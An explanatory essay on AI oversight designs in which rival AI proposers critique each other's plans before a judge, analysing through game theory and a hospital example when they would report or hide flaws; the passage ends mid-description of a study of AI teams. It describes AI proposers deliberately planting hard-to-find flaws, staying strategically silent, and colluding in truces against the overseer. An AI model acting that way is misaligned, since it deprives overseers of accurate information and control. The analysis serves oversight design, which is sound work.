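# Whether rival AI proposers have incentives to expose flaws in each other's plans

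## What is the proposal that rival AI systems should check each other's plans?

Some designs for using advanced AI safely never let one system both choose a plan and carry it out. Several AI systems, called *proposers*, each submit a plan and earn a reward if it is adopted. *Critics*, which can be rival proposers or systems with no plan of their own, report flaws in the plans. The *judge*, who is a human or a system acting for one, adopts one plan or rejects them all. Other systems then carry out the adopted plan.

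The designers want this to work even with systems that nobody fully trusts. A proposer may have picked up aims that its developers never intended and include something in its plan that serves them, or it may have made a mistake. In either case, the designers hope that a rival of equal ability will find the problem and tell the judge. The rival must be able to find the problem, and the reward must make reporting it worthwhile. The second condition has had much less attention.

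### The open agency model

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Eric Drexler, who developed it as a researcher at the University of Oxford. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) addresses an old worry that a very capable AI system might make perverse plans which people fail to recognise in time. It proposes that other AI systems with comparable capabilities monitor plans and actions, warn of trouble and intervene if necessary.

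In his 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler described this as a general architecture and contrasted it with the single powerful agent of most earlier writing on AI risk. Such an agent has its own goals, makes plans that people may be unable to read, and acts on them itself. In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts. Generative models return many different plans, most of which are discarded, and independent critics help people compare the rest. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in steps, on a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. His small-scale example is travel planning, where software suggests options, the traveller chooses, and software makes the reservations. He expects the pattern to suit jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug.

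Plans in Drexler's essay have to be written in a form that other components can act on, so a critic can read them. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. He also stresses that the architecture describes roles and relationships rather than the systems that fill them, so one large model could in principle fill every role. Whether two systems are rivals therefore depends on how the designer prompts and rewards them, and even two copies of the same model could be rivals.

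The 2023 essay lists proposing and criticising as separate jobs. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in the newsletter *AI Prospects* in January 2025, brings them closer together. In it, generative models "compete to develop brilliant proposals and critiques", and humans choose with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems. A later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps this wording almost unchanged and concludes that trustworthy results come from the structure of tasks and oversight, without any guarantee that each component is reliable. Drexler also argues that designers can readily prevent collusion among the components, for instance by restricting how they communicate.

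Drexler does not specify in these essays how a system wins the competition. If a model competes on both plans and critiques, its reward might depend on its plan, its critique, or some mixture of the two. This is a large gap, given how much he relies on the competitive structure.

### Why a judge would want help from rivals

People are not very good at spotting a bad plan that reads well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then executed it. Users who took part in both stages could fix some imperfect plans and some errors in execution, but their involvement did not bring their trust into line with how well the assistant had done. He et al. suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant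 when it was wrong. Most adults understand these everyday tasks, whereas a judge assessing a plan for a chemical plant has less knowledge to rely on.

Having an AI system do the judging helps only partly. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) wrote up experiments from published machine-learning papers as proposals of about a thousand words, then made a second version of each with one damaging flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. AI judges saw both versions and scored a point only if they picked the sounder one in both orders of presentation. Guessing would score 25%. Opus 5, one of the two strongest models in the test, scored 77.9%. Reviewers with graduate training estimated that 86% of the pairs contained a real and consequential flaw, so even an ideal judge would fall somewhat short of 100%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower when rating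 each proposal on its own than in single side-by-side comparisons.

The models often identified the relevant problem but accepted it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed version because it was more specific. Hints improved their judgments a good deal. On a harder subset of the pairs, Ebadian and colleagues told two of the models that one of the designs contained a flaw, and accuracy rose. Telling them the type of flaw as well brought the largest further gain. A judge would want roughly this kind of help from a critic. However, the hints were always true, and they came from researchers who had no stake in which design the models chose.

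There is also decent evidence that AI critics can find flaws that people miss. In the experiments in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code, each caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than paid human reviewers did. The reviewers had enough experience with the programming language but sometimes lacked knowledge of the subject matter, so they were not the best human reviewers available.

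More recently, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewing set-ups. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. This supports Drexler's insistence on diverse critics, since different systems overlook different things. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader would ask for. A plan can also go wrong by leaving out a step. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments, and nobody knows how many of those that didn't identify planted errors were sound. A judge would have to sort through them.

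None of these critics had a stake in the work they reviewed. Economic theory gives some reason to think that self-interested systems could serve a user too. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) is a formal study of a user who consults several AI models, each misaligned in a different way. Its central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' objectives comes close to the user's. For example, if one provider cares too much about speed and another too much about caution, a suitable mixture may match what the user wants. Under that assumption, strategic interaction between the providers can give the user the full benefit of one perfectly aligned model. The assumption fails if all the providers share a bias, because averaging cannot remove it.

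The rules of the competition also matter. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models providers that first commit to a way of conversing with users, after which each user chooses a provider and decides what to do. If providers can tailor their behaviour to each user, a weak condition of this kind is enough to give every user outcomes comparable to those from a perfectly aligned model. If they must treat all users alike, the same condition also permits stable outcomes in which the providers' behaviour tells users nothing useful. The two models show that competing providers can end up giving users no useful information, and that this may depend on a seemingly harmless design choice, though neither model covers systems that attack each other's plans.

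### Rival proposers, outside critics and debaters

Discussions of AI oversight tend to run together three arrangements in which an AI system argues against something.

A rival proposer has its own plan in the contest. It criticises the other plan because lowering the judge's opinion of that plan may help its own, and it will presumably weigh each criticism by how much it helps. An outside critic, such as CriticGPT or the reviewing systems that Litvak tested, has no plan in the contest. Its incentives come entirely from how the designer rewards critiques, and it loses nothing if the judge rejects every plan. Debate is a method of training and oversight in which two AI systems argue before a judge and one of them wins. The designer typically assigns them opposite sides, so a verdict against one is a verdict for the other. Two rival proposers, by contrast, can both write bad plans and both lose.

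Evidence about one of these arrangements does not automatically apply to the others. A high rate of caught bugs shows that a critic without a plan can find errors, but not that a system competing to have its own plan adopted would report them. The open agency model allows both outside critics and rival proposers, and the later wording, which describes competition in proposals and critiques, suggests that the same system may often produce both.

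### A hospital group chooses between two plans

Suppose a hospital group wants to replace its patient-record system and asks two AI proposers how to do it. Plan A switches every ward over in one weekend, while Plan B goes ward by ward over a year. The group's management, as the judge, can adopt A, adopt B, or *reject both* and keep the old system.

Each plan may contain a *flaw*, a feature that would make the judge value the plan less if the judge understood it. For example, plan A's conversion software might drop old allergy notes, or plan B might split a patient's prescriptions between the old and new systems if the patient changes wards halfway through the year. The definition depends on what the judge cares about and would understand, so a drawback that management already knows about and has accepted does not count.

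An *accusation* is a critic's claim that a plan has a flaw, and it may be true or false. If a critic says the allergy notes will be missing, the hospital's technicians can check by converting a few hundred old records and comparing them with the originals. The missing notes are therefore a *checkable flaw*, one that the judge can confirm with reasonable effort once somebody has pointed it out. If the critic instead predicts that tired nurses will go back to paper by Monday morning, the judge may have no practical way to find out before the weekend.

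The proposers' rewards are separate from the hospital's interests. Under a *zero-sum reward*, one proposer gains exactly what the other loses in every outcome. For example, the proposer of the adopted plan might receive +1 and the other −1, with 0 for each if the judge rejects both. A simple prize of 1 for getting a plan adopted is not zero-sum, because neither proposer gets the prize if the judge rejects both plans.

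For the hospital, a sound plan is worth +10, a flawed plan −10 and rejecting both 0. Each plan has a hidden flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the other. An unexamined plan is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4 on average. That is better than keeping the old system, so a judge who learns nothing more adopts one of the two plans at random. A judge who knew about every flaw would do much better:

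| Case | Probability | Average value if the judge picks at random | Value if the judge knows every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plans sound | 0.49 | +10 | +10 |
| Only plan A flawed | 0.21 | 0 | +10 |
| Only plan B flawed | 0.21 | 0 | +10 |
| Both plans flawed | 0.09 | −10 | 0 |
| Average over all cases | | +4 | +9.1 |

Perfect criticism would thus be worth 5.1 to the hospital, more than an unexamined plan is worth. Examining one plan would provide most of this. If the judge learned only whether plan A was flawed, it would adopt A when A was sound and otherwise adopt B unexamined, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = +8.2. The remaining 0.9 comes entirely from the cases in which both plans are flawed and the judge should reject both.

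The numbers are deliberately simple, and they show what the hospital would gain from criticism but not whether anyone will offer it. Suppose the proposer of plan B discovers the missing allergy notes in plan A. Does it gain by telling the judge, even if its rival could report a flaw in plan B in return? Might it do better to confess that flaw first? If both plans use the same faulty conversion software, so that their flaws are no longer independent, which proposer would want to mention it? How much should management trust the warning about tired nurses when it comes from a system that benefits if management believes it? And would the hospital learn more if it paid a critic with no plan of its own for each flaw that its technicians could confirm?

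## When does a proposer gain by revealing a rival's flaw?

In the hospital example, suppose A's proposer notices that plan B splits the prescriptions of patients who change wards halfway through the year. The hospital's technicians can confirm this by moving an invented patient between wards in a test copy of the software. The proposer whose plan is adopted gets the simple prize of 1.

If A's proposer keeps quiet about the flaw in plan B, and nobody has found fault with plan A, management values both plans at +4 and picks one at random, so plan A has a 1/2 chance of adoption. If the proposer reports the flaw and the technicians confirm it, plan B is worth −10 and plan A is still worth +4, so management adopts plan A with certainty. The hospital gains too, because a random pick between a flawed plan B and an unexamined plan A is worth −3 on average, while adopting plan A is worth +4.

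### What the calculation assumes

This result assumes that A's proposer can see the flaw, the judge can check it, reporting it takes no effort or resources, the report doesn't discredit plan A, and B's proposer can't respond by revealing a flaw in plan A.

The result largely holds if the assumptions about checking and cost are relaxed slightly. Suppose the technicians confirm a real flaw with probability *s*, and a failed check leaves management undecided between the plans. Reporting then raises A's chance of adoption by *s*/2, so the proposer reports whenever its disclosure cost is less than *s*/2 of the prize. With *s* = 0.8, that threshold is 40% of the prize.

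The result is more sensitive to the assumption about A's own plan. Once plan B is ruled out, management compares plan A with keeping the old system, and A is worth adopting only if its chance of a flaw is below 1/2. If learning of B's flaw makes management suspicious enough of A to put that chance above 1/2, it keeps the old system. By revealing the flaw, A's proposer has then reduced its own chance of adoption from 1/2 to 0.

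Something like this may have happened in the Chinese dairy industry in 2008, when some producers added melamine to infant formula to make its protein content look higher. China reported an estimated 300,000 victims, and six infants died. Li and Peeters (2013), in *Rivalry information acquisition and disclosure*, ask why competitors who had not adulterated their milk did not report those who had. The competitors may not have known, or they may have foreseen that other countries would ban all Chinese dairy products, as many did, so exposing a rival would have hurt the honest firms too.

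To see the effect of retaliation, suppose both plans are flawed, each proposer knows the other's flaw, and they decide simultaneously whether to report it. Management takes each plan at face value unless someone reports its flaw. The table gives the average rewards of A's and B's proposers, in that order, under the simple prize and the zero-sum reward.

| Who reports | Prize for adoption | Zero-sum reward |
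|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Only A's proposer | 1, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Only B's proposer | 0, 1 | −1, +1 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the prize, reporting is never worse than silence, but it isn't always better, because A's proposer gets 0 either way if B's proposer reports. Both proposers also do better if neither reports than if both do, so they have a reason to seek a truce. Under the zero-sum reward, reporting is strictly better whatever the rival does, because it raises the proposer's reward from 0 to +1 or from −1 to 0, and the pair gains nothing from a truce.

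The argument therefore still holds when B's proposer can expose plan A, as long as it would do so whether or not A's proposer reports. The argument weakens if B's proposer can wait and report only if A's proposer has reported first.

### Opposed parties with evidence they cannot fake

The classic treatment of this problem is Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986. It examines the conventional belief that competition among parties trying to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. The parties in its model provide verifiable information, so they can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

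They found that a judge may not need competition if the judge is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what an interested party wants. Such a judge can assume that whatever the party leaves out is unfavourable to it. If a builder bidding for a contract shows no certificate for the wiring, the judge supposes that the wiring failed its inspection. A naive judge, or one who doesn't know that wiring certificates exist, cannot make this inference, and competition is not generally enough to make up for that. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the judge's need for sophistication and prior knowledge, because a rival builder, for example, will mention the missing certificate.

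Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, give a short proof for a judge with two options. Two parties know the true situation and can freely prove it. Compared with the judge, one leans towards the first option and the other towards the second. Whenever the first option is really better for the judge, the party leaning that way wants it too. If the judge were about to choose wrongly, that party could prove the facts and change the decision. The same holds for the other option, so the judge chooses correctly in every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone). The judge has to understand the evidence but doesn't have to interpret anyone's silence. With only one party, the judge can still choose wrongly when that party wants an option that an informed judge would refuse.

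But the hospital can also reject both plans, and it should when both are flawed. The argument extends to this case if, for every wrong decision, at least one party prefers the right decision and can prove that it is right. Suppose A's proposer has already exposed plan B, and management is about to adopt plan A, which is also flawed. Under the zero-sum reward, B's proposer would rather see both plans rejected, because it then gets 0 instead of −1. Under the simple prize, it gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to hide or report A's flaw, and even a slight disadvantage to reporting it is enough to keep the proposer quiet.

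A zero-sum reward can also work when the parties do not yet hold any evidence. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study parties that each commission a test without knowing what it will show. The judge sees both the tests and their results. Either party can commission a test that reveals everything, so neither has to accept less than it would get under full revelation. Since one party's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that either. Neither party therefore benefits from leaving the judge uncertain. Outside some knife-edge cases, every equilibrium reveals the truth, or at least enough of it for a judge with a limited set of options to choose the best one.

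The tests have to be good enough, though, because zero-sum competition can reduce what the judge learns if the parties have access to only a very limited set of them. Ravindran and Cui also contrast their result with earlier models in which each party can reveal information only about itself and the truth does not fully come out. A designer who wants proposers to police each other should therefore give them access to each other's plans and the means to test them, rather than just inviting each to make the best case for its own plan.

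The parties need not be opposed on everything. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* describes a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every system prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but favors its sponsor's drugs. Because each drug has a single manufacturer, these biases cancel out across the systems, provided all the relevant companies take part. Two hospital proposers that both cared somewhat about patients would be in a similar position, disagreeing only about the contract.

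The order in which the judge hears the parties may also matter. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) concludes that consulting informed agents with opposed interests one after another, in public, is the only consultation method that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. A manager using this method needs no mediator and makes no commitments in advance. The result may not carry over to rivals whose own plans are at stake, since hearing them in turn lets the second proposer retaliate.

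All these results also depend on evidence that the judge can verify. In Sanesi and Vaccari's main model, parties can misstate the facts at some loss to themselves, and a second party checks the first but also adds its own distortions.

### Silence about one's own plan and silence about a rival's

The judge's assumption that withheld evidence must be unfavourable leads to what economists call *unravelling*. In a market, sellers who know the quality of their products, and can prove it at negligible cost, have strong incentives to do so voluntarily. Hotz and Xiao trace this result to independent 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

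Suppose a plan's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and its author wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible. If no author showed any evidence, the judge would estimate 2.5. An author whose plan is rated 3 or 4 can do better by proving its quality. Once those authors do, a silent author's plan must be rated 1 or 2, so the judge's estimate for it falls to 1.5. An author whose plan is rated 2 then gains by proving its quality too. Only an author whose plan is rated 1 has nothing to gain by showing evidence, so the judge concludes that a silent author's plan is rated 1.

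A rival wants the judge's estimate of the plan to be low, so the process runs the other way. The rival first reveals plans rated 1 and 2. Silence then means 3 or 4, with an average of 3.5, so the rival gains by revealing a 3 as well. That leaves the rival silent only about plans rated 4. A judge should therefore read an author's silence as bad news about the plan and a rival's silence as good news.

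In practice, an author's silence about flaws in its own plan is more informative than a rival's. The author presumably knows its plan, whereas the rival may not have looked for flaws or may have found none. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) allows for parties who may have no evidence, and this is enough to stop unravelling. Authors with the worst plans can then appear to have no evidence, and so can a rival that has found a flaw but prefers not to reveal it.

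However, unravelling among authors requires a judge who responds to every small improvement in the evidence. Without such a judge it can fail, which makes rivals more useful. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a judge with a finite number of possible actions and finds that the party with the evidence may then be able to withhold some of it. In the hospital example, if plan A were the only plan, management would value it at +4 without any evidence and adopt it. An author with a sound plan would have no reason to prove it was sound, because it would be adopted anyway, so an author with a flawed plan could also stay silent without revealing the flaw.

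Management could respond by refusing any plan whose author hasn't proved it sound. Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical judge does the same, and in theory this gets the hospital all the information it needs from a single author. But it is close to impossible to prove that a plan for a whole hospital has no flaws, so management would reject sound plans along with flawed ones. It is much easier for a rival to prove that a plan is flawed, because showing one patient whose prescriptions end up in two places is enough.

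### How much a judge can infer from a rival's silence

Suppose A's proposer has a 0.8 probability of finding and reporting a flaw in plan B if there is one, and the technicians would recognize any false report. Out of 100 plans like B, 30 are flawed. The proposer reports 24 of these and stays silent about the other 6, as well as the 70 sound plans. If it stays silent about B, the chance that B is flawed therefore falls from 0.30 to 6/76, or about 0.08.

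More generally, if the proposer reports a flaw with probability *r*, the chance that a plan is flawed when the proposer reports nothing is 0.3(1 − *r*)/(1 − 0.3*r*). The last column of the table shows the hospital's average result if both proposers independently report at that rate and management rejects any plan with a confirmed flaw.

| Chance that a rival reports a flaw | Chance of a flaw after silence | Value of a plan after silence | Hospital's average result |
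|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +10 | +9.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | +8.4 | +7.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | +6.5 | +6.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| 0 | 0.30 | +4 | +4 |

A proposer also loses more by staying silent about a rival's flaw when the judge is attentive. Suppose only A's proposer has inspected the other plan, and management knows this and expects it to report flaws at a rate of 0.8. If the proposer reports nothing, plan B is worth +8.4 to management and plan A only +4, so management adopts B. Reporting a real flaw therefore raises A's chance of adoption from 0 to 1. The proposer also has an incentive to report a flaw when there is none, which is a serious problem wherever the judge cannot check.

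The figure of 0.8 combines the chance that the proposer spots a flaw with the chance that it then reports it. Management could estimate the chance of spotting by planting flaws in trial plans, much as Litvak did with psychology papers. Such trials are weak evidence of the chance of reporting, because an AI system that readily reports a planted flaw in an exercise may behave differently when its own plan is at stake. Suppose A's proposer does spot 80% of flaws but, for fear of retaliation, reports only a quarter of those. Then *r* is 0.2, and the chance of a flaw when the proposer stays silent is 0.26, while a management that still relies on 0.8 believes it is 0.08.

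With the original numbers, this mistake wouldn't change the decision, since plan B is worth adopting either way. But suppose a flawed plan costs the hospital 50 instead of 10. An unexamined plan is then worth −8 on average, so without a rival, management would keep the old system. If management believes a rival would have reported a flaw with probability 0.8, it values a plan with no reported flaw at +5.3 and adopts it. If the true probability is 0.2, the plan is worth −5.3, and the hospital would have been better off without the rival.

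### When the rival knows less than the author

Li and Peeters examine what consumers can infer when they don't know whether a firm has investigated its rival's product. In their model, an established firm can pay to investigate a newcomer's product, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and can then prove the result to the public. Consumers don't know what an investigation would cost the firm or whether it carried one out. If the two products are substitutes, so the firm loses when the newcomer's product looks good, it reveals low quality and conceals high quality.

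Let *c* be the probability that the firm has investigated. Consumers who hear nothing then estimate the newcomer's quality at (1 − √(1 − *c*))/*c*, and the firm reveals any quality below that estimate. When *c* is close to 0, the estimate is close to 0.5, the average for all newcomers. At *c* = 0.75 it is 0.67, so the firm would reveal even a better-than-average quality of 0.6. At *c* = 1 unravelling is complete.

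The finding reverses if the products are complements, meaning that the firm earns more when the newcomer looks good. The firm then never reveals that the newcomer's quality is low. Proposers competing for a single contract are more like makers of substitutes. But if the hospital took the software from one proposer and the staff training from the other, and paid both only if the whole project went ahead, each would have a reason to protect the other's reputation.

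Li and Peeters also find that firms return to full disclosure if a regulator makes investigation compulsory or reimburses its cost, because a silent firm can no longer pass as ignorant. A judge could likewise require every proposer to inspect its rivals' plans. In Li and Peeters's numerical examples, forcing full disclosure lowered total welfare because the investigations cost more than the information was worth. The result could easily differ where a hidden flaw would do great harm.

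A gap in knowledge can also affect which plans proposers write. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) models an author who picks a project and cares what an observer thinks of it before the results are known. A challenger wants the observer to think badly of the project. Both sometimes obtain proof of how the project will turn out, which the author shows only if it is good news and the challenger shows only if it is bad.

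They illustrate the author's temptation with a safe project worth 4 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, for an average of 3. The observer expects the safe project, so it assumes a value of 4 if it sees no proof. The author cares only about the observer's opinion and obtains proof half the time. With no challenger, switching to the gamble would bring an average opinion of 4.5, because the author can show a 6 and hide a 0. The author would therefore switch, although the safe project is worth more on average. If a challenger also obtains proof half the time, it exposes half of the zeros. The gamble then brings an average opinion of only 3.5, so the author keeps to the safe project. If the challenger obtains proof just one time in ten, the gamble brings 4.3, and the author would still switch.

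Ben-Porath and colleagues calculate how bad the author's choice of project can be in the worst case. If the author obtains proof half the time, cares only about others' opinion and faces no challenger, the chosen project may be worth as little as 67% of the best one available. A challenger who obtains proof a quarter of the time raises this minimum to 75%, and one who obtains it 40% of the time raises it to 86%. When the two are equally well informed, the author chooses the best project. A challenger who is better informed than the author makes the choice worse again, because challengers publicise failures and keep quiet about successes. Authors then become too cautious and pass over good projects that might go wrong.

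With AI proposers, a plan's author will often have the advantage over its rival. A system that has deliberately put a flaw in its plan knows where the flaw is, while its rival has to search the whole plan. The model suggests that a judge in this position should expect plans that combine impressive prospects with risks the rival is unlikely to find.

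## When does a rival prefer to stay silent?

In the simplest version of the hospital contest, A's proposer raises its chance of adoption from 1/2 to 1 by reporting the flaw in plan B. This assumes that it loses nothing by reporting, that its rival cannot answer the report or repair the plan, and that nobody else is competing. If any of these conditions fails, a proposer that has found a real flaw may do better to stay silent.

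### When reporting is costly

A's proposer might have to use computing time to show that plan B splits patients' prescriptions, when it could have used that time to improve plan A. It might also have to reveal a testing method that its rival could copy. Both are *disclosure costs*. Silence can have a *concealment cost*, which is the expected penalty from the chance that the judge will later discover what the proposer knew and cut its reward. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* gives the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

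The same paper models how one party's disclosures change when the judge also hears from another. In the hospital's case, the judge might want to know whether plan A is better than plan B. Each proposer may have a piece of evidence, which it can show or hide but not fake, and the two pieces are independent clues to the truth, like the results of separate tests. Each proposer wants the judge to be as confident as possible that its own plan is better. The effect of hearing from both depends on the net cost of showing evidence, which is the disclosure costs minus the concealment costs.

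If the net cost is zero, adding a second party gives the judge another source of information without changing what the first party shows. A's proposer shows any evidence that is more favourable to A than what the judge would infer from silence. When the evidence is exactly as favourable as that inference, the proposer agrees with a judge who has heard nothing from it, so it has no reason to expect further evidence to move the judge in either direction.

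Suppose that showing evidence lowers a proposer's score by 0.1, on a scale where moving the judge's probability that A is better from 0 to 1 is worth 1, and that silence leaves the judge at 0.5. A proposer who favours A and whose evidence puts the probability at 0.6 does equally well either way, because showing the evidence brings 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. But if the judge will also see a test that is right 80% of the time, the proposer does better by staying silent. Based on its evidence, it sees a 56% chance that the test will favour A and move the judge from 0.5 to 0.8, and a 44% chance that the test will go against A and move the judge to 0.2. It therefore expects silence to leave the judge at about 0.54 on average, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by showing its evidence.

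With a net concealment cost of 0.1, hiding evidence is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the proposer, so the borderline evidence is the evidence that puts the probability at 0.4. A proposer holding it knows that the judge's estimate for plan A is too high and expects the test to lower it. Hiding the evidence would then leave the judge at about 0.46 on average, which is worth only 0.36 after the penalty, so the proposer shows it. More generally, when one party shows more, the other shows less under a disclosure cost and more under a concealment cost, whether the two want the judge to believe the same thing or opposite things.

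With a disclosure cost, adding an opposed party can therefore leave the judge worse off. In an example from the paper, each party has an 80% chance of having evidence. The evidence is conclusive 30% of the time and otherwise a weak clue, which points the right way 70% of the time. Showing evidence lowers a party's payoff by 0.36. If A's proposer were the only party, it would show a weak clue in A's favour, because its payoff would be 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, while silence would leave the judge's belief in A at about 0.31. If B's proposer also shows its weak clues, A's proposer can expect silence to leave that belief at about 0.38, so it hides its own. In equilibrium, both parties show only conclusive evidence, and the judge's average squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.1864 with one party.

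The judge loses little from adding a second party in this example, and the cost of reporting is high, at more than a third of the value of changing the judge's mind completely. Still, the example shows that a second opinion can hurt. Lowering the cost of reporting can also hurt, because the judge can do as well with two opposed parties as with one when the cost is 0.38, but not when it is 0.36.

When parties are penalized for hiding evidence, an extra party always helps the judge, because it brings its own evidence and makes the others more forthcoming. A hospital that brings in a rival proposer should therefore also penalize hiding flaws. Reporting can still be a burden, as long as the expected penalty for silence is greater. To apply the penalty, the hospital needs some chance of finding out what a silent proposer knew, perhaps from records of the tests it ran.

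Two AI proposers that inspect the same plans may well find the same evidence. In that case, if each might also have found nothing, opposed proposers each show less than they would alone, even if showing evidence takes no effort. When neither shows anything, the judge has to consider that B's proposer may be hiding something favourable to plan A, which makes silence less damaging for A's proposer. The proof that opposed parties bring out the truth doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that both always have the evidence.

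The model also assumes that a party's reward rises steadily with the judge's belief. But a proposer competing for a contract cares mainly about which plan wins, so a report that would decide the winner may be worth making whatever the rival does. The results probably apply best to evidence that shifts the judge's opinion only slightly.

### When the rival can answer

When both hospital plans are flawed and both proposers know it, the simple prize gives them a reason to agree to stay silent, because silence is worth 1/2 to each and exposing each other's flaws is worth nothing to either. The agreement still fails if they must report at the same time and cannot add to their reports, because neither loses anything by reporting.

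The outcome may change if B's proposer can wait for A's report and then reply. Once management has confirmed the flaw in plan B, B's proposer has lost. It gains nothing from exposing plan A, so in a single contest its threat to do so isn't very convincing, and even a slight disadvantage to replying would remove the threat. But if management would ask for new plans after rejecting both, and this second contest is worth 0.4 to each proposer, B's proposer gains 0.4 by replying. A's proposer can then expect 0.4 if it reports and 1/2 if it keeps quiet. B's proposer faces the same choice, so both keep quiet and the hospital adopts a flawed plan.

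This truce depends on each proposer being able to answer the other's reports. A proposer that knows its rival can't reply can expose the rival's flaws without risking retaliation, which gives the rival a reason to report first. Management could put both proposers in this position by ending the contest with a round of sealed reports. A proposer that had already admitted its own flaw would also have less to lose from a reply, though the admission might lose it the contract.

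If the proposers keep quiet whenever both plans are flawed but report all other flaws, the hospital's average result falls from +9.1 to +8.2. If the hospital loses 50 instead of 10 from a flawed plan, the same silence lowers the average from +9.1 to +4.6. But only a proposer with a sound plan would then report a flaw, since a truthful reply cannot hurt it, so a report of a flaw in plan B would be evidence that plan A is sound.

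The threat of a reply works because management can reject both plans, an option that protects the hospital when both are bad. If management had to adopt one, the proposers' rewards would always add up to 1, so one could gain only if the other lost. A reply would only bring both back to a 1/2 chance, and A's proposer would lose nothing by reporting first. When management can reject both, the rewards add up to 1 if it adopts a plan and 0 if it doesn't. Both proposers therefore want it to adopt one, which gives them a reason not to expose each other's flaws.

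Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn of a similar danger in debate. They define debate as a zero-sum game and note that other rewards can encourage an attitude of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". For instance, both debaters might be rewarded when both answers seem good, or penalized when the debate is inconclusive. Management's rejection of both plans has the same effect as that penalty. Kovařík and Carey list collusion as a limitation of their analysis and do not model it. In the hospital example, a zero-sum reward would remove the reason for a truce even if a second contest followed, because that contest would also be worth 0 on average.

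Proposers that compete repeatedly can sustain a truce, in which neither exposes the other's flaws, even if their reports are simultaneous. Suppose two proposers compete for a series of similar contracts, 30% of plans are flawed, and a single report would end the truce for good. Under the truce, each proposer wins half of the contests. Without it, each wins 45.5%, because management rejects both plans in the 9% of contests where both are flawed. The truce is therefore worth 0.045 per contest to each proposer, while breaking it can bring an immediate gain of 0.5, so it holds only if each expects at least eleven or so further contests. If 45% of plans were flawed, five would be enough. AI systems that write plans all day could easily meet that often, but human firms bidding for hospital contracts might not.

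### When several rivals know about the flaw

With three proposers, exposing a flaw in plan B helps the proposers of both A and C. Each plan starts with a 1/3 chance of adoption, and once B is eliminated, A and C each have a 1/2 chance. The proposer that reports the flaw gains 1/6, and the other gains the same without doing anything. With *n* proposers, each rival gains 1/(*n* − 1) − 1/*n*, or 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)), which shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

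In the table, a report costs 1/20 of the prize. All the rivals know about the flaw and decide at the same time whether to report it, with no way to agree on who should. Each reports with the probability that makes reporting and waiting equally attractive to the others. With three proposers this probability is 0.7, so the chance that both rivals wait is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

| Number of proposers | Each rival's gain if someone exposes the flaw | Chance that nobody reports it |
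|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 9% |
| 4 | 1/12 | 46% |
| 5 | 1/20 | 100% |

With five proposers, a rival gains no more than it loses by reporting a flaw, so even if all four rivals detect the flaw, none has an incentive to report it.

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, found a similar effect in lobbying. Lobbyists can improve their own case or sabotage a particular rival. Sabotaging one rival also benefits all the others, so it occurs mainly in contests with few participants. Exposing a real flaw hurts a rival in much the same way, but it helps the judge. Having many competitors may therefore reduce sabotage but also deprive the judge of useful criticism.

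The problem is smaller if everyone knows which plan is ahead. Suppose management announces that it intends to adopt plan B and would choose at random among the other four if B fell through. Each rival's gain from exposing B is then 1/4 instead of 1/20, and the chance that nobody reports the flaw falls from 100% to about 12%. If management also names a second choice, that plan's proposer gains the whole prize by exposing B, so it has no reason to wait for another rival to do it. A judge with many proposers should probably announce a provisional ranking and then ask for objections. Flaws in low-ranked plans would go unreported, but the judge has little use for those reports.

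AI systems may also leave problems for one another to handle when they aren't competing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams on software tasks where safety conflicted with cost. One task called for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible on the data provided. A single agent had to choose the balance itself. In the standard team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

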